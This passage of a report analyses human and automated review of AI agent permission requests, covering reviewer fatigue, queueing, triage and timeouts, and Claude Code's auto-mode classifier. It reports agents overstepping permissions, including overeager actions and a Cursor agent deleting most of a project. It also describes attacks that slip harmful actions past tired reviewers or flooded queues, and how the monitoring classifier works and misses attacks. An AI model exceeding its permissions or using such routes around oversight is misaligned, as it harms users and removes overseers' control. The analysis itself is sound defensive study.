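Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands. The approval rate may be high because most requests are safe. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

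Other evidence suggests that people check some requests more closely than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 77 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. In Yan's group that had to approve or reject every action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

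Salerno and colleagues also found signs of inattention. Just under half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported.

Most requests are safe, which could explain the 97 percent approval rate but not why testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The harm from those misses depends partly on how common dangerous requests are. A team that decides 800 requests per shift sees one dangerous request every two and a half working weeks if one in 10,000 is dangerous, and eight per shift if one in 100 is.

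### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse with each request, sending them more requests can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews and then declines:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

Here n is the number of reviews so far. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onward.

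Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those that reach a threshold to a reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review. If the threshold is low, the reviewer sees nearly all the dangerous actions but tires sooner and approves many of them. The least harm gets through at an escalation rate between these extremes. Turan calculated that rate for 125 agent actions, of which 83 needed approval or should have been blocked.

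| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Escalation rate that lets the least harm through | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. Turan labelled all 125 actions and deliberately included many hard cases. Three language-model personas labelled the same actions and agreed only moderately. The exact percentages therefore mean little outside this set.

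The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfectly accurate, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure is typical, most misses are unrelated to fatigue, and shorter sessions would prevent only a few of them.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action behind harmless ones, with C equal to 25. When the software escalated 88 percent of harmless actions, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40 percent chance of success. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

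For the ten reviewers, Turan's formula gives a catch rate that changes during the day even when latency does not. At 100 requests an hour, each reviewer makes ten decisions an hour, reaching the 25th after two and a half hours and the 80th at the end of the shift. If C is 25 and dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, the reviewers catch about 65 percent of those actions overall, but only 20 percent in the last hour. At 80 requests an hour, when the queue is short, they still catch only about 76 percent overall.

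At 150 requests an hour, the catch rate during the shift is the same as at 100, because each reviewer still makes ten decisions an hour. If reviewers stay late to clear the backlog, they decide the last 400 requests with a reliability of 20 percent, and the average catch rate for the whole day falls to about half.

### Short waits and missed harm

Reviewers can also keep the queue short by reading less. If the ten reviewers cut each review from 6 minutes to 3.8, they can keep up with 150 requests an hour. With the random arrivals and exponential review times used earlier, average latency is about 10 minutes.

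Naito gives a simple formula for what this costs:

missed errors = V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of items, p is the share that contain an error and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect. The number detected is V × p × d. If one percent of the shift's 1,200 requests are harmful, there are 12 harmful actions. With a catch rate of 75 percent, reviewers stop nine and miss three. If faster reading lowers the catch rate to 45 percent, they stop five or six and miss six or seven. The organisation's records then show short waits and fewer blocked actions, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

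A delay forecast can also look accurate because reviewers are hurrying. At 150 requests an hour, the BPR curve predicts a latency of 10.6 minutes, close to the 10 minutes that the hurried team achieves by cutting more than a third of the time from every review. A forecaster who compared only the two latencies might wrongly conclude that the curve describes human review well.

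## Batching and triage

Reviewers can batch related requests, reading the shared context once and then deciding them together. They can also triage, choosing which requests to review first, later or not at all. Traffic on a road link allows neither, because two cars cannot share one trip and nobody can decide that one of the trips is unnecessary.

### Deciding related requests together

Suppose a six-minute review consists of four minutes reading the context (the task, the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps) and two minutes deciding on the action. Five requests from the same task then take 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 minutes instead of 30, or 2.8 minutes each. The ten reviewers' capacity rises from 100 requests an hour to about 214. For batches of k requests, it is

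capacity = 600/(2 + 4/k)

Batches of two give a capacity of 150 requests an hour, and batches of ten give 250. No batch size can raise capacity above 300, because each request still needs two minutes of its own.

Agents often send reviewers related requests. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent works. They note that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts.

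The gain depends on the share of review time spent on context, which may be less than two-thirds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps lengthened the median decision from 23.4 to 38.6 seconds, so context took about 40 percent of the time. At that share, batches of five would raise capacity by 46 percent instead of 114. This is a rough estimate, because different volunteers saw each prompt.

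Batches also take time to fill. Suppose the 150 requests an hour come from 30 tasks, each sending one every 12 minutes. In a batch of five from the same task, the first request waits 48 minutes for the last, and the average wait is 24 minutes. Adding a one-minute wait for a free reviewer and 14 minutes for the review gives a latency of 39 minutes, compared with just over two hours for single reviews in an eight-hour overload. But at 80 requests an hour from 16 such tasks, batching raises latency from about 7 minutes to 38. Reviewers can avoid this added delay by batching only requests that are already waiting. Batches then get larger as the backlog grows, so review capacity rises when a queue forms, whereas road capacity can drop.

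An agent that waits for an answer after each request can't fill a batch alone. The batch has to combine requests from several agents on the same project, or the agent has to ask for several permissions at once.

Seeing a task's requests together might also help reviewers notice violations that no single request reveals. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had the full log but still approved 29 of 80 requests (36%) whose violation depended on earlier steps, compared with 10 of 40 (25%) whose violation was visible in the request itself. The experiment did not test batches.

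The drawback of batching is that one mistake, such as taking a live database for a test copy, can make all five approvals wrong. If all five actions are harmful and the catch rate is 75 percent, the chance that every action gets through is about one in a thousand with five independent reviews, but one in four with a single judgement. The expected number of harmful approvals is the same, but separate reviews almost always stop at least one action, which could alert the organisation to the others.

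A "don't ask again" button approves an open-ended batch of commands that the reviewer has not seen. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions accumulate and that current systems have no systematic way to reduce them.

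### Approving a whole plan

Approving an agent's plan batches the review of every action in a task. If checking the plan for a 12-action task takes ten minutes, reviewers save 62 of the 72 minutes they would need to review the actions separately. Ten reviewers could check 60 such plans an hour, covering 720 actions.

Some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously than single prompts. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as single prompts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who concentrate their supervision on planning, some of whom have two models draft competing plans to expose gaps. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they have found a danger in it.

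In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent that asked questions and then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten participants changed the first plan. Some of the plans may have needed no changes.

A better test of careful reading uses plans with known errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. One flawed plan put two currency trades in a single step, so the agent would make only one of them. Between 3 and 27 percent of participants judged correctly whether to trust the flawed plans, depending on the task and how much they could intervene, compared with 75 to 97 percent for the correct plans. Most people apparently trusted whatever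 plan they saw. When participants could edit the plans, they slightly improved one flawed plan on average and made all three correct ones worse. The participants were crowd workers using an old model, GPT-3.5, so trained reviewers might do better.

Asking the model to revise its plan is not a reliable remedy. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that revision could increase people's trust without making them better at judging the plan. The model's explanations did improve their judgement.

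Even a careful reading of the plan covers only what the agent intends to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, several of whom treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared plans with behaviour in 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or took them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced the violations. These models are well behind today's best, and skipping a test is less serious than exceeding a permission, but the results show that approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

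Software can compare each action with the approved plan and send any that depart from it back to a reviewer. If a fifth of the 12 actions depart from the plan and need six minutes each, a task takes 24.4 minutes of review in total. Capacity then falls from 720 actions an hour to 295, which is still almost three times the original 100. Hossain and colleagues built a related monitor, which traces what data went into each file and checks the next action against the user's restrictions. It detected 89 percent of violations in their tests. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 percent.

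### Putting the riskiest requests first

Batching reduces the work per request, but reordering the queue doesn't change the total work. Suppose 30 of the 150 hourly requests are high-risk. If reviewers always take those first, they have time for 70 of the other 120, and the backlog of ordinary requests grows by 50 an hour. After eight hours, 400 requests are open, as before, but all of them are ordinary. If reviewers had taken requests in order of arrival, about 80 of the 400 left until the next day would have been high-risk.

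Queueing theory gives the average wait for each group. The formula assumes random arrivals, the same exponential distribution of review times for both groups, and reviewers who finish what they are doing before they take a high-risk request:

high-risk wait = w/(1 − xh)

ordinary wait = w/((1 − xh)(1 − x))

Here xh is high-risk demand divided by capacity, x is the total load ratio, and w is the average time until a reviewer is free (zero if one already is). With ten reviewers and 90 requests an hour, 18 of them high-risk, w is 0.4 minutes. High-risk requests wait 0.5 minutes on average and ordinary ones 4.9, whereas all requests would wait an average of 4.0 minutes if reviewers took them in order of arrival.

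At 150 requests an hour, all ten reviewers are always busy and one of them finishes a review every 0.6 minutes on average, so w is 0.6. The high-risk wait is 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.9 minutes. The formula for ordinary requests doesn't apply when x is above one, so their wait is calculated from the fluid queue instead. The day's requests still wait 2,400 hours in total, but almost all of that now falls on the 960 ordinary ones, whose average wait rises from 2 hours to 2.5.

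High-risk and ordinary requests now have separate delay curves, and a single BPR forecast cannot represent both. The high-risk wait stays short until high-risk requests alone approach 100 an hour, but ordinary requests wait longer than they would without priorities. A manager who tracks only high-risk requests would miss that longer wait. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes the same problem in radiology, where research limited to the patients that an AI program prioritises can overlook delays for everyone else.

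Taking short requests first can reduce the average wait, even though the total work stays the same. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that nine reviews in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 24. At 150 requests an hour, the short ones need 540 of the 600 available minutes, so the team can keep up with them. The backlog then grows by 12.5 requests an hour instead of 50, and all of them are long. The average wait falls from two hours to 30 minutes, but the long requests wait five hours on average. This would be a bad policy if long scripts were also the most dangerous requests.

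### When risk labels are wrong

Priorities depend on software that can tell which requests are high-risk. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled an AI program that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. They calculated how labelling errors change the number of scans in each group. For review requests, the same equation is

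priority requests per hour = demand × [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

where p is the share of requests that are truly high-risk, Se is the share of those that the software labels correctly, and Sp is the share of ordinary requests that it labels correctly. The table applies this to the ten reviewers at 150 requests an hour over an eight-hour shift, with p at 20 percent.

| High-risk requests labelled correctly | Ordinary requests labelled high-risk | Priority requests per hour | Wait with priority | Wait without priority | Average wait of truly high-risk requests |
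|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 0.9 min | 2.5 h | 0.9 min |
| 90% | 10% | 39 | 1.0 min | 2.7 h | 17 min |
| 90% | 40% | 75 | 2.4 min | 4.0 h | 26 min |
| 70% | 10% | 33 | 0.9 min | 2.6 h | 47 min |

The most harmful labelling error is missing a high-risk request. In the second row, 27 of the 30 high-risk requests that arrive each hour wait about a minute. The three that the software misses wait 2.7 hours, longer than they would if the team had no priorities. False alarms matter less until the priority group exceeds reviewer capacity. If the software labels 90 percent of high-risk requests correctly, this happens when it also labels more than 61 percent of ordinary requests as high-risk.

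Thompson and colleagues found that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed clinics. In their study, radiologists stop reading a scan as soon as a more urgent one arrives, so the waiting times are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Letting requests through unreviewed

If batching and reordering are not enough, some requests have to go without human review, or the backlog will keep growing. At a steady load ratio x above one, reviewers cannot reach a fraction 1 − 1/x of requests, which is a third at a ratio of 1.5 and half at a ratio of 2. The organisation can choose which requests go unreviewed, but it can reduce their number only by adding capacity or cutting demand.

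In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out how to choose. Each task arrives with a risk score between 0 and 1, and software either decides it automatically or escalates it to a team of experts. An automatic decision has an expected error cost, which rises with the risk score and when the automated system becomes less reliable. Escalation has a fixed cost, plus the cost of making other tasks wait. The best policy is to escalate when

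error cost ≥ review cost + V(q + 1) − V(q)

where V(q) is the expected future cost with q tasks in the queue. The difference V(q + 1) − V(q) is the cost of adding one more task, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. It is low when reviewers are idle and rises with the backlog, because a new task then delays others. The risk score needed for escalation therefore rises too. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly conclude that congestion should make reviewers more selective about which AI outputs they check.

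In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the error cost in normal conditions is 50 times the square of the risk score, and a review costs 2. If the shadow price is 6, the threshold is 0.4, because 50 × 0.4² = 2 + 6. If the shadow price rises to 16, the threshold becomes 0.6, and the software decides tasks with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 by itself.

When the automated system becomes unreliable, the simulated error cost doubles to 100 times the squared score. If the shadow price stays at 6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and people review more tasks. But unreliability also leads to more escalations later, which raises the shadow price. A rise from 6 to 14 would keep the threshold at 0.4, and a larger rise would increase it. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if error costs rise at least as much as the shadow price for every risk score and queue length. In their simulation, unreliability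 adds nothing to the error cost at a score of zero, so this condition holds only if the shadow price never rises. The simulated threshold fell anyway, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The simulation compared three policies for a content moderation team that receives ten tasks a minute. Total cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with a threshold that responded to the queue, and 26.1 with one that also responded to reliability. Responding to reliability reduced cost only slightly but cut the severe error rate from 4.7 to 2.5 percent.

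The fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left an average of 0.22 tasks in the system, including those under review, so the five reviewers were almost always idle. The paper also gives their combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers who each decide 1.2 tasks a minute can decide only six. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire.

It also assumes that the automated system's reliability is always known. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the right answer is available only for tasks the software escalates, and only after an expert has dealt with them. A higher threshold during a backlog would then give the organisation less evidence about its automatic decisions, and a longer queue would delay that evidence.

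#### The limit of any threshold

An organisation's safety standard limits how high the threshold can rise. Wang and Rachev define the standard as a cap on the expected cost of automatic errors, which sets a maximum threshold for each level of reliability. Every task above that maximum must go to a human expert. If these tasks arrive faster, on long-run average, than the experts can review them, no policy can both meet the standard and keep the queue finite.

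Suppose the ten reviewers can handle 100 requests an hour and must see at least 60 an hour when the automated system is reliable and 180 when it is not. They can keep up only if the system is unreliable less than one-third of the time. At 20 percent, the average is 84 requests an hour, and at 40 percent it is 108. Even when the team can keep up on average, waits can be long, because three unreliable hours would leave a backlog of 240 requests that takes six reliable hours to clear.

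#### A delay curve that depends on the rule

If the escalation threshold responds to the backlog, the delay curve depends on the rule the organisation chooses. Suppose 150 requests an hour would normally need review, and the software escalates one fewer per hour for each request in the queue. The queue settles at 50 requests and the wait at half an hour. Over an eight-hour shift, about 350 requests go through unreviewed and 50 are still waiting. Without the rule, all 400 would be waiting.

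A stricter rule would shorten the wait further. If the software escalated 6.5 fewer requests an hour for each request already waiting, latency would settle at 10.6 minutes, which matches the BPR forecast only by coincidence.

### Timeouts

AWS warns that without timeouts, agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable, and *SARC* calls escalation without a time limit "deferred autonomy". Passing an expired request to a second reviewer helps only if that person has time to review it.

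With a half-hour timeout and 150 requests an hour, the wait reaches the limit after one hour. From then on, a third of new requests expire, for a total of 350 by the end of the shift. The gentler threshold rule lets through the same number, but only those with the lowest risk scores. A timeout in a first-come, first-served queue ignores risk, so about 70 of the 350 expired requests would be high-risk.

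The next table compares average waits over an eight-hour overload, excluding review time. A fifth of requests are high-risk, and every request is labeled correctly. The batching figures include the time to fill each batch.

| Load ratio | BPR | Order of arrival | Batches of five | High-risk first: high-risk | High-risk first: ordinary | Requests that expire with a half-hour timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
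| 1.2 | 1.9 min | 48 min | 24 min | 0.8 min | 1 h | 110 of 960 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 min | 2 h | 25 min | 0.9 min | 2.5 h | 350 of 1,200 |
| 2.0 | 14.4 min | 4 h | 40 min | 1.0 min | 5 h | 750 of 1,600 |

Whether expired requests are refused or approved matters more than how many there are. Suppose one percent of requests are harmful. Refusing all 350 expired requests blocks about 346 harmless actions, while approving them lets three or four harmful ones go ahead unchecked.

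Refusing requests also does little to shorten the queue if agents resubmit them. If every refused request returned immediately, 400 would still be undecided at the end of the shift. By then the log would record roughly 800 submissions an hour, only 150 of them new, and a forecaster who counted them all would calculate a load ratio of 8.

An attacker could exploit either rule by flooding the queue. If reviewers take requests in order of arrival and each request expires after half an hour, about 50 harmless requests are enough to make the next one expire. The attacker can then get a harmful action through without review if expired requests are approved, or stop legitimate work if they are refused.

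Refusal is usually safer when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, and approval is easier to justify when a later reviewer can reverse the action. But refusal can also do harm. If an agent asks to halt a faulty payment run and nobody answers in time, refusing the request lets the payments continue.

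## Adding reviewers, automating review and switching it off

The ten reviewers cannot decide all 150 requests an hour. Unless more reviewers join them, software has to decide some of the requests, or some go unreviewed.

### Staffing for 150 and 1,000 requests an hour

At six minutes each, 150 requests an hour keep 15 reviewers busy all the time. A team with no spare time cannot clear a backlog that builds up by chance. If the organisation wants 15 percent slack, it needs 15 ÷ 0.85 = 17.6, or 18 reviewers. At 1,000 requests an hour, it needs 100 ÷ 0.85 = 117.6, or 118. These are the people reviewing at any moment. With the breaks and meetings assumed earlier, the rota needs 23 people in the first case and 146 in the second.

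The larger team could manage with less slack. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average wait is 43 seconds for the team of 18 and about one second for the team of 118. At 1,000 requests an hour, a team of 105 would keep the average wait to 37 seconds with less than 5 percent slack.

This is because chance variation grows more slowly than the workload. The number of requests that need a reviewer at any moment typically varies by about the square root of its average. That is about four for an average of 15, or a quarter of the workload, and ten for an average of 100, or a tenth. The benefit depends on every reviewer being able to take any request. If the organisation split 120 reviewers into ten specialist teams of twelve, requests would wait 1.3 minutes on average, compared with less than a second in a single pool.

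Pooling reviewers protects only against random variation. If reviews take 10 percent longer than the organisation measured, 1,000 requests an hour will keep 110 reviewers fully busy, so a team of 105 will be overloaded while a team of 118 can still keep up.

The queue also grows while new reviewers train. Suppose the organisation hires eight people to join the ten, training takes four weeks, and two of the ten spend half their time teaching. Capacity falls to 90 requests an hour, so at 150 an hour the backlog grows by 480 per shift and reaches 9,600. The full team of 18 then reduces it by only 30 an hour, so clearing it takes another eight weeks. The first request to arrive after training ends waits 53 working hours. For the same request, the BPR curve gives 6.4 minutes, because the load ratio is now 0.83.

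A growing organisation has to hire for the demand it will have when training ends. If requests grow by 10% a month and hiring and training take three months, 150 requests an hour become 200 in that time, and the team needs 24 reviewers instead of 18.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When demand exceeds it, the system must add reviewers, pause low-priority agents or introduce latency. Pausing agents works at once, but cutting 150 requests an hour to 85 would mean pausing the agents that send 43 percent of the requests. Introducing latency reduces demand only if agents stop working while they wait; otherwise it just moves the queue.

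### The share that can reach a person

An automated reviewer can decide some requests itself and escalate the rest. At 85 percent utilisation, the ten reviewers can take 85 escalations an hour, with an average wait of about two minutes. Therefore

largest human share = 0.85 × capacity/demand

where demand includes the requests that the automated reviewer decides. The limit is 57 percent of 150 requests an hour, but only 8.5 percent of 1,000.

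Even these shares may be too high, because the requests that software cannot decide are probably the slow ones. In the earlier example, nine reviews in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 24. If the automated reviewer decides all the short ones, the team can review 25 of the remaining requests an hour, and the largest human share of 1,000 requests is 2.1 percent.

Fatigue could also lower the limit. In Turan's model, with each reviewer's reliability declining after 25 reviews, ten people can make 250 fully reliable decisions in a shift. That is 21 percent of the requests if 150 arrive an hour, and 3 percent if 1,000 do.

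A system can send people fewer requests without catching less misbehaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a comparison in which targeted escalation caught about 15 percent more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight at the same false-positive rate, but cautions that this is one comparison at one setting.

### How much review different agents need

The share that needs human review depends on how well the software can identify its own wrong answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidney function had worsened after a scan, and reported its confidence in the answer. If that confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a human.

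Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together had to get at least 76 percent of verdicts right, with enough statistical confidence to rule out a lucky result. No clinicians took part. The researchers instead assumed that human review gives the right answer 90 percent of the time.

The table converts four of their results into staffing for 1,000 cases an hour, using six-minute reviews and 15 percent slack.

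| System | Correct without review | Share sent to a human | Human reviews per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 213 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 296 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 392 | 47 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 677 | 80 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would need 12 more reviewers. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

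Fourteen systems qualified with partial review, sending between 21.3 and 67.7 percent of cases to a human. At 150 cases an hour, the limit for ten reviewers is 57 percent, and twelve of the fourteen systems would stay within it. At 1,000 cases an hour, the limit falls to 8.5 percent, and none would come close to meeting it. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9 percent of cases to a human but failed to qualify, and Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a human.

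The reliability target matters more than the choice of system. A target of 76 percent is modest, since the best systems already got 75.7 percent right without help. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed human review for more than 90 percent of cases.

The results also depend on reviewers staying accurate under load. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.4 qualifies only if human review is right at least 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5. If overload cut reviewers' accuracy from 90 to 75 percent, only Sonnet 5 would still qualify.

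Clinical audits differ from permission requests, and a clinician may need far longer than six minutes. Individual results are also noisy because some systems state only a few different confidence levels, which limits the choice of threshold. Qwen-3.7-Plus sent 61.9 percent of cases to a human partly because its nearest usable threshold produced 87.4 percent reliability, well above the target.

### Claude Code's auto mode

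Claude Code's auto mode automates review by having a classifier check actions in place of the user. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. When it became the default on some plans in August, Anthropic left it optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change.

Anthropic's March article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Reading and searching files needs no check, because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also need no check, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and delegating work to other agents.

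The classifier is a language model with more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the organisation, or turning off logging. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a harmful action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate filter scans that content and warns the agent about suspected attacks.

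The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested the check on real actions by its employees and on synthetic attempts to steal data. "Overeager" actions are dangerous ones that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
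|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is about nine actions out of 52, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

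At these rates, 1,000 harmless actions an hour would produce 85 false alarms with the first stage alone and four with both stages. If people had to decide every flagged action, those 85 would take up the ten reviewers' entire limit. An organisation with more reviewers could therefore use a more cautious filter that misses less.

Auto mode blocks flagged actions instead of sending them to a person, and tells the agent to find a safer way. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session.

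At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session would need an average of 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 mistaken refusals. The user gets few requests, and most of them therefore probably come from sessions in which an agent keeps trying something the classifier flags as dangerous.

The March figures may no longer describe the current classifier. Anthropic later strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. In the separate test described earlier, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

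### When AI assistance lengthens the wait

An automated reviewer can save time on most requests and still create long delays if its mistakes come back as work. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that either does each task by hand or checks a draft prepared by AI. If an error escapes the check, the same team has to correct it later. The average human time for an AI-assisted task is therefore

checking time + chance that an error escapes × average correction time

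A longer check lets fewer errors through, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors would escape any check.

In their main example, a manual task takes an hour on average, with little variation. AI-assisted tasks take half an hour each to check, and 15 percent later need corrections that average about two hours and 20 minutes. AI-assisted tasks therefore average 51 minutes, nine minutes less than manual ones. But the squared coefficient of variation, cs² in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

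If one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination of less work per task and longer waits the "variance wedge". When the team is busier, the time saved matters more. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI. The two are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. In general, AI shortens the wait if

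(1 + cA²)/(1 + cH²) < (τH/τA)² × (1 − xA)/(1 − xH)

where τ is the mean human time per task, x is the load ratio, c² is the squared coefficient of variation, and A and H stand for AI-assisted and manual work.

The wedge covers only the time before work starts, and in this example it makes little difference to total time. When the nine minutes saved on each task are included, AI assistance is slower only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and never by much more than a minute. Rarer but longer corrections would increase the loss.

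#### Why congestion leads to less checking

Their model also lets the reviewer decide how long to check each draft. As in Wang and Rachev's model, reviewer time costs more when the queue is busy. The best policy is to skip any draft whose estimated risk of error is below

threshold = cost of reviewer time/(effectiveness of checking × loss from an escaped error)

A draft above the threshold gets a check just long enough to bring its remaining risk down to that level.

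Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of tasks, one of which has more high-risk drafts. Those drafts take longer to check, which makes the queue busier and reviewing time more valuable. The threshold rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent. Checking also becomes less thorough, and the best checking time for a draft with a 50 percent risk of error falls from 46 minutes to 13.

The team in this example is busy only 50 percent of the time with the first workload and 62 percent with the second, so the effect does not require an overload. It does depend on the chosen cost values, which do not come from a real team. The model shows what a reviewer who weighed all the costs would do, and real reviewers may act differently.

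#### Two conditions for relieving an overload

For AI assistance to stabilise an overloaded queue, it has to reduce the average human time per task, including corrections. It also has to handle a large enough share of the tasks:

AI-assisted share > (demand × τH − available time)/(demand × (τH − τA))

Suppose the ten reviewers get 150 requests an hour and an AI summary cuts the check from six minutes to two. If one assisted request in ten later needs ten minutes of corrections, assisted requests take three minutes on average, and the reviewers can keep up only if more than two-thirds of requests are assisted. If the corrections take 40 minutes, the average is six minutes and the assistance saves no time. At 1,000 requests an hour, the average would have to be under 36 seconds even if every request were assisted.

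Bartolucci and Vivo warn that these conditions can appear to hold when they do not. If another department or customers deal with the escaped errors, the review team's records leave out part of the cost.

### Users who switch approval off

Planners adopted the BPR curve to predict which routes drivers would choose. An agent usually cannot choose a faster queue, but its user can often avoid the wait by turning approval off.

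In the earlier example of 200 agents that stop for review, latency was an hour. Suppose users switch approval off if latency exceeds 15 minutes. They will do so until only 125 agents still stop for review, the most that the blocking formula allows at a latency of 15 minutes. The other 75 agents work without review. With 300 agents, 175 would work without review, and latency would still be 15 minutes.

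The standard BPR curve would badly underestimate this. It reaches 15 minutes only at a load ratio of 1.78, so it would predict that 178 agents stay under review and only 22 leave.

If the organisation hired five more reviewers, latency would also stay at 15 minutes, but 187 of the 200 agents would be under review instead of 125. Judged by latency alone, the new reviewers would seem to have achieved nothing. Real users differ in how long they will wait, so latency would not stay exactly constant, but departures would still hide part of the overload.

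The users' choice may not suit the organisation. A user who bypasses review gets all the time saved, while colleagues and customers may bear much of the harm if the agent deletes a shared database.

Some users make this choice. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the April 2026 study described earlier. According to the study, these users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Strict limits can also lead users to switch off safeguards. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

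The count does not show how much more dangerous automatic approval is. The reports came mainly from GitHub issues, social media and product forums, and 83 of them described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The 80 cases are 28 percent of the total, but nobody knows what share of all sessions with these tools used automatic approval. If that share was also about 28 percent, the count would be no evidence that automatic approval adds danger.

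Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users who have written their own rules to approve shell commands is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules cover only harmless commands, so not everyone in these figures has given up on review.

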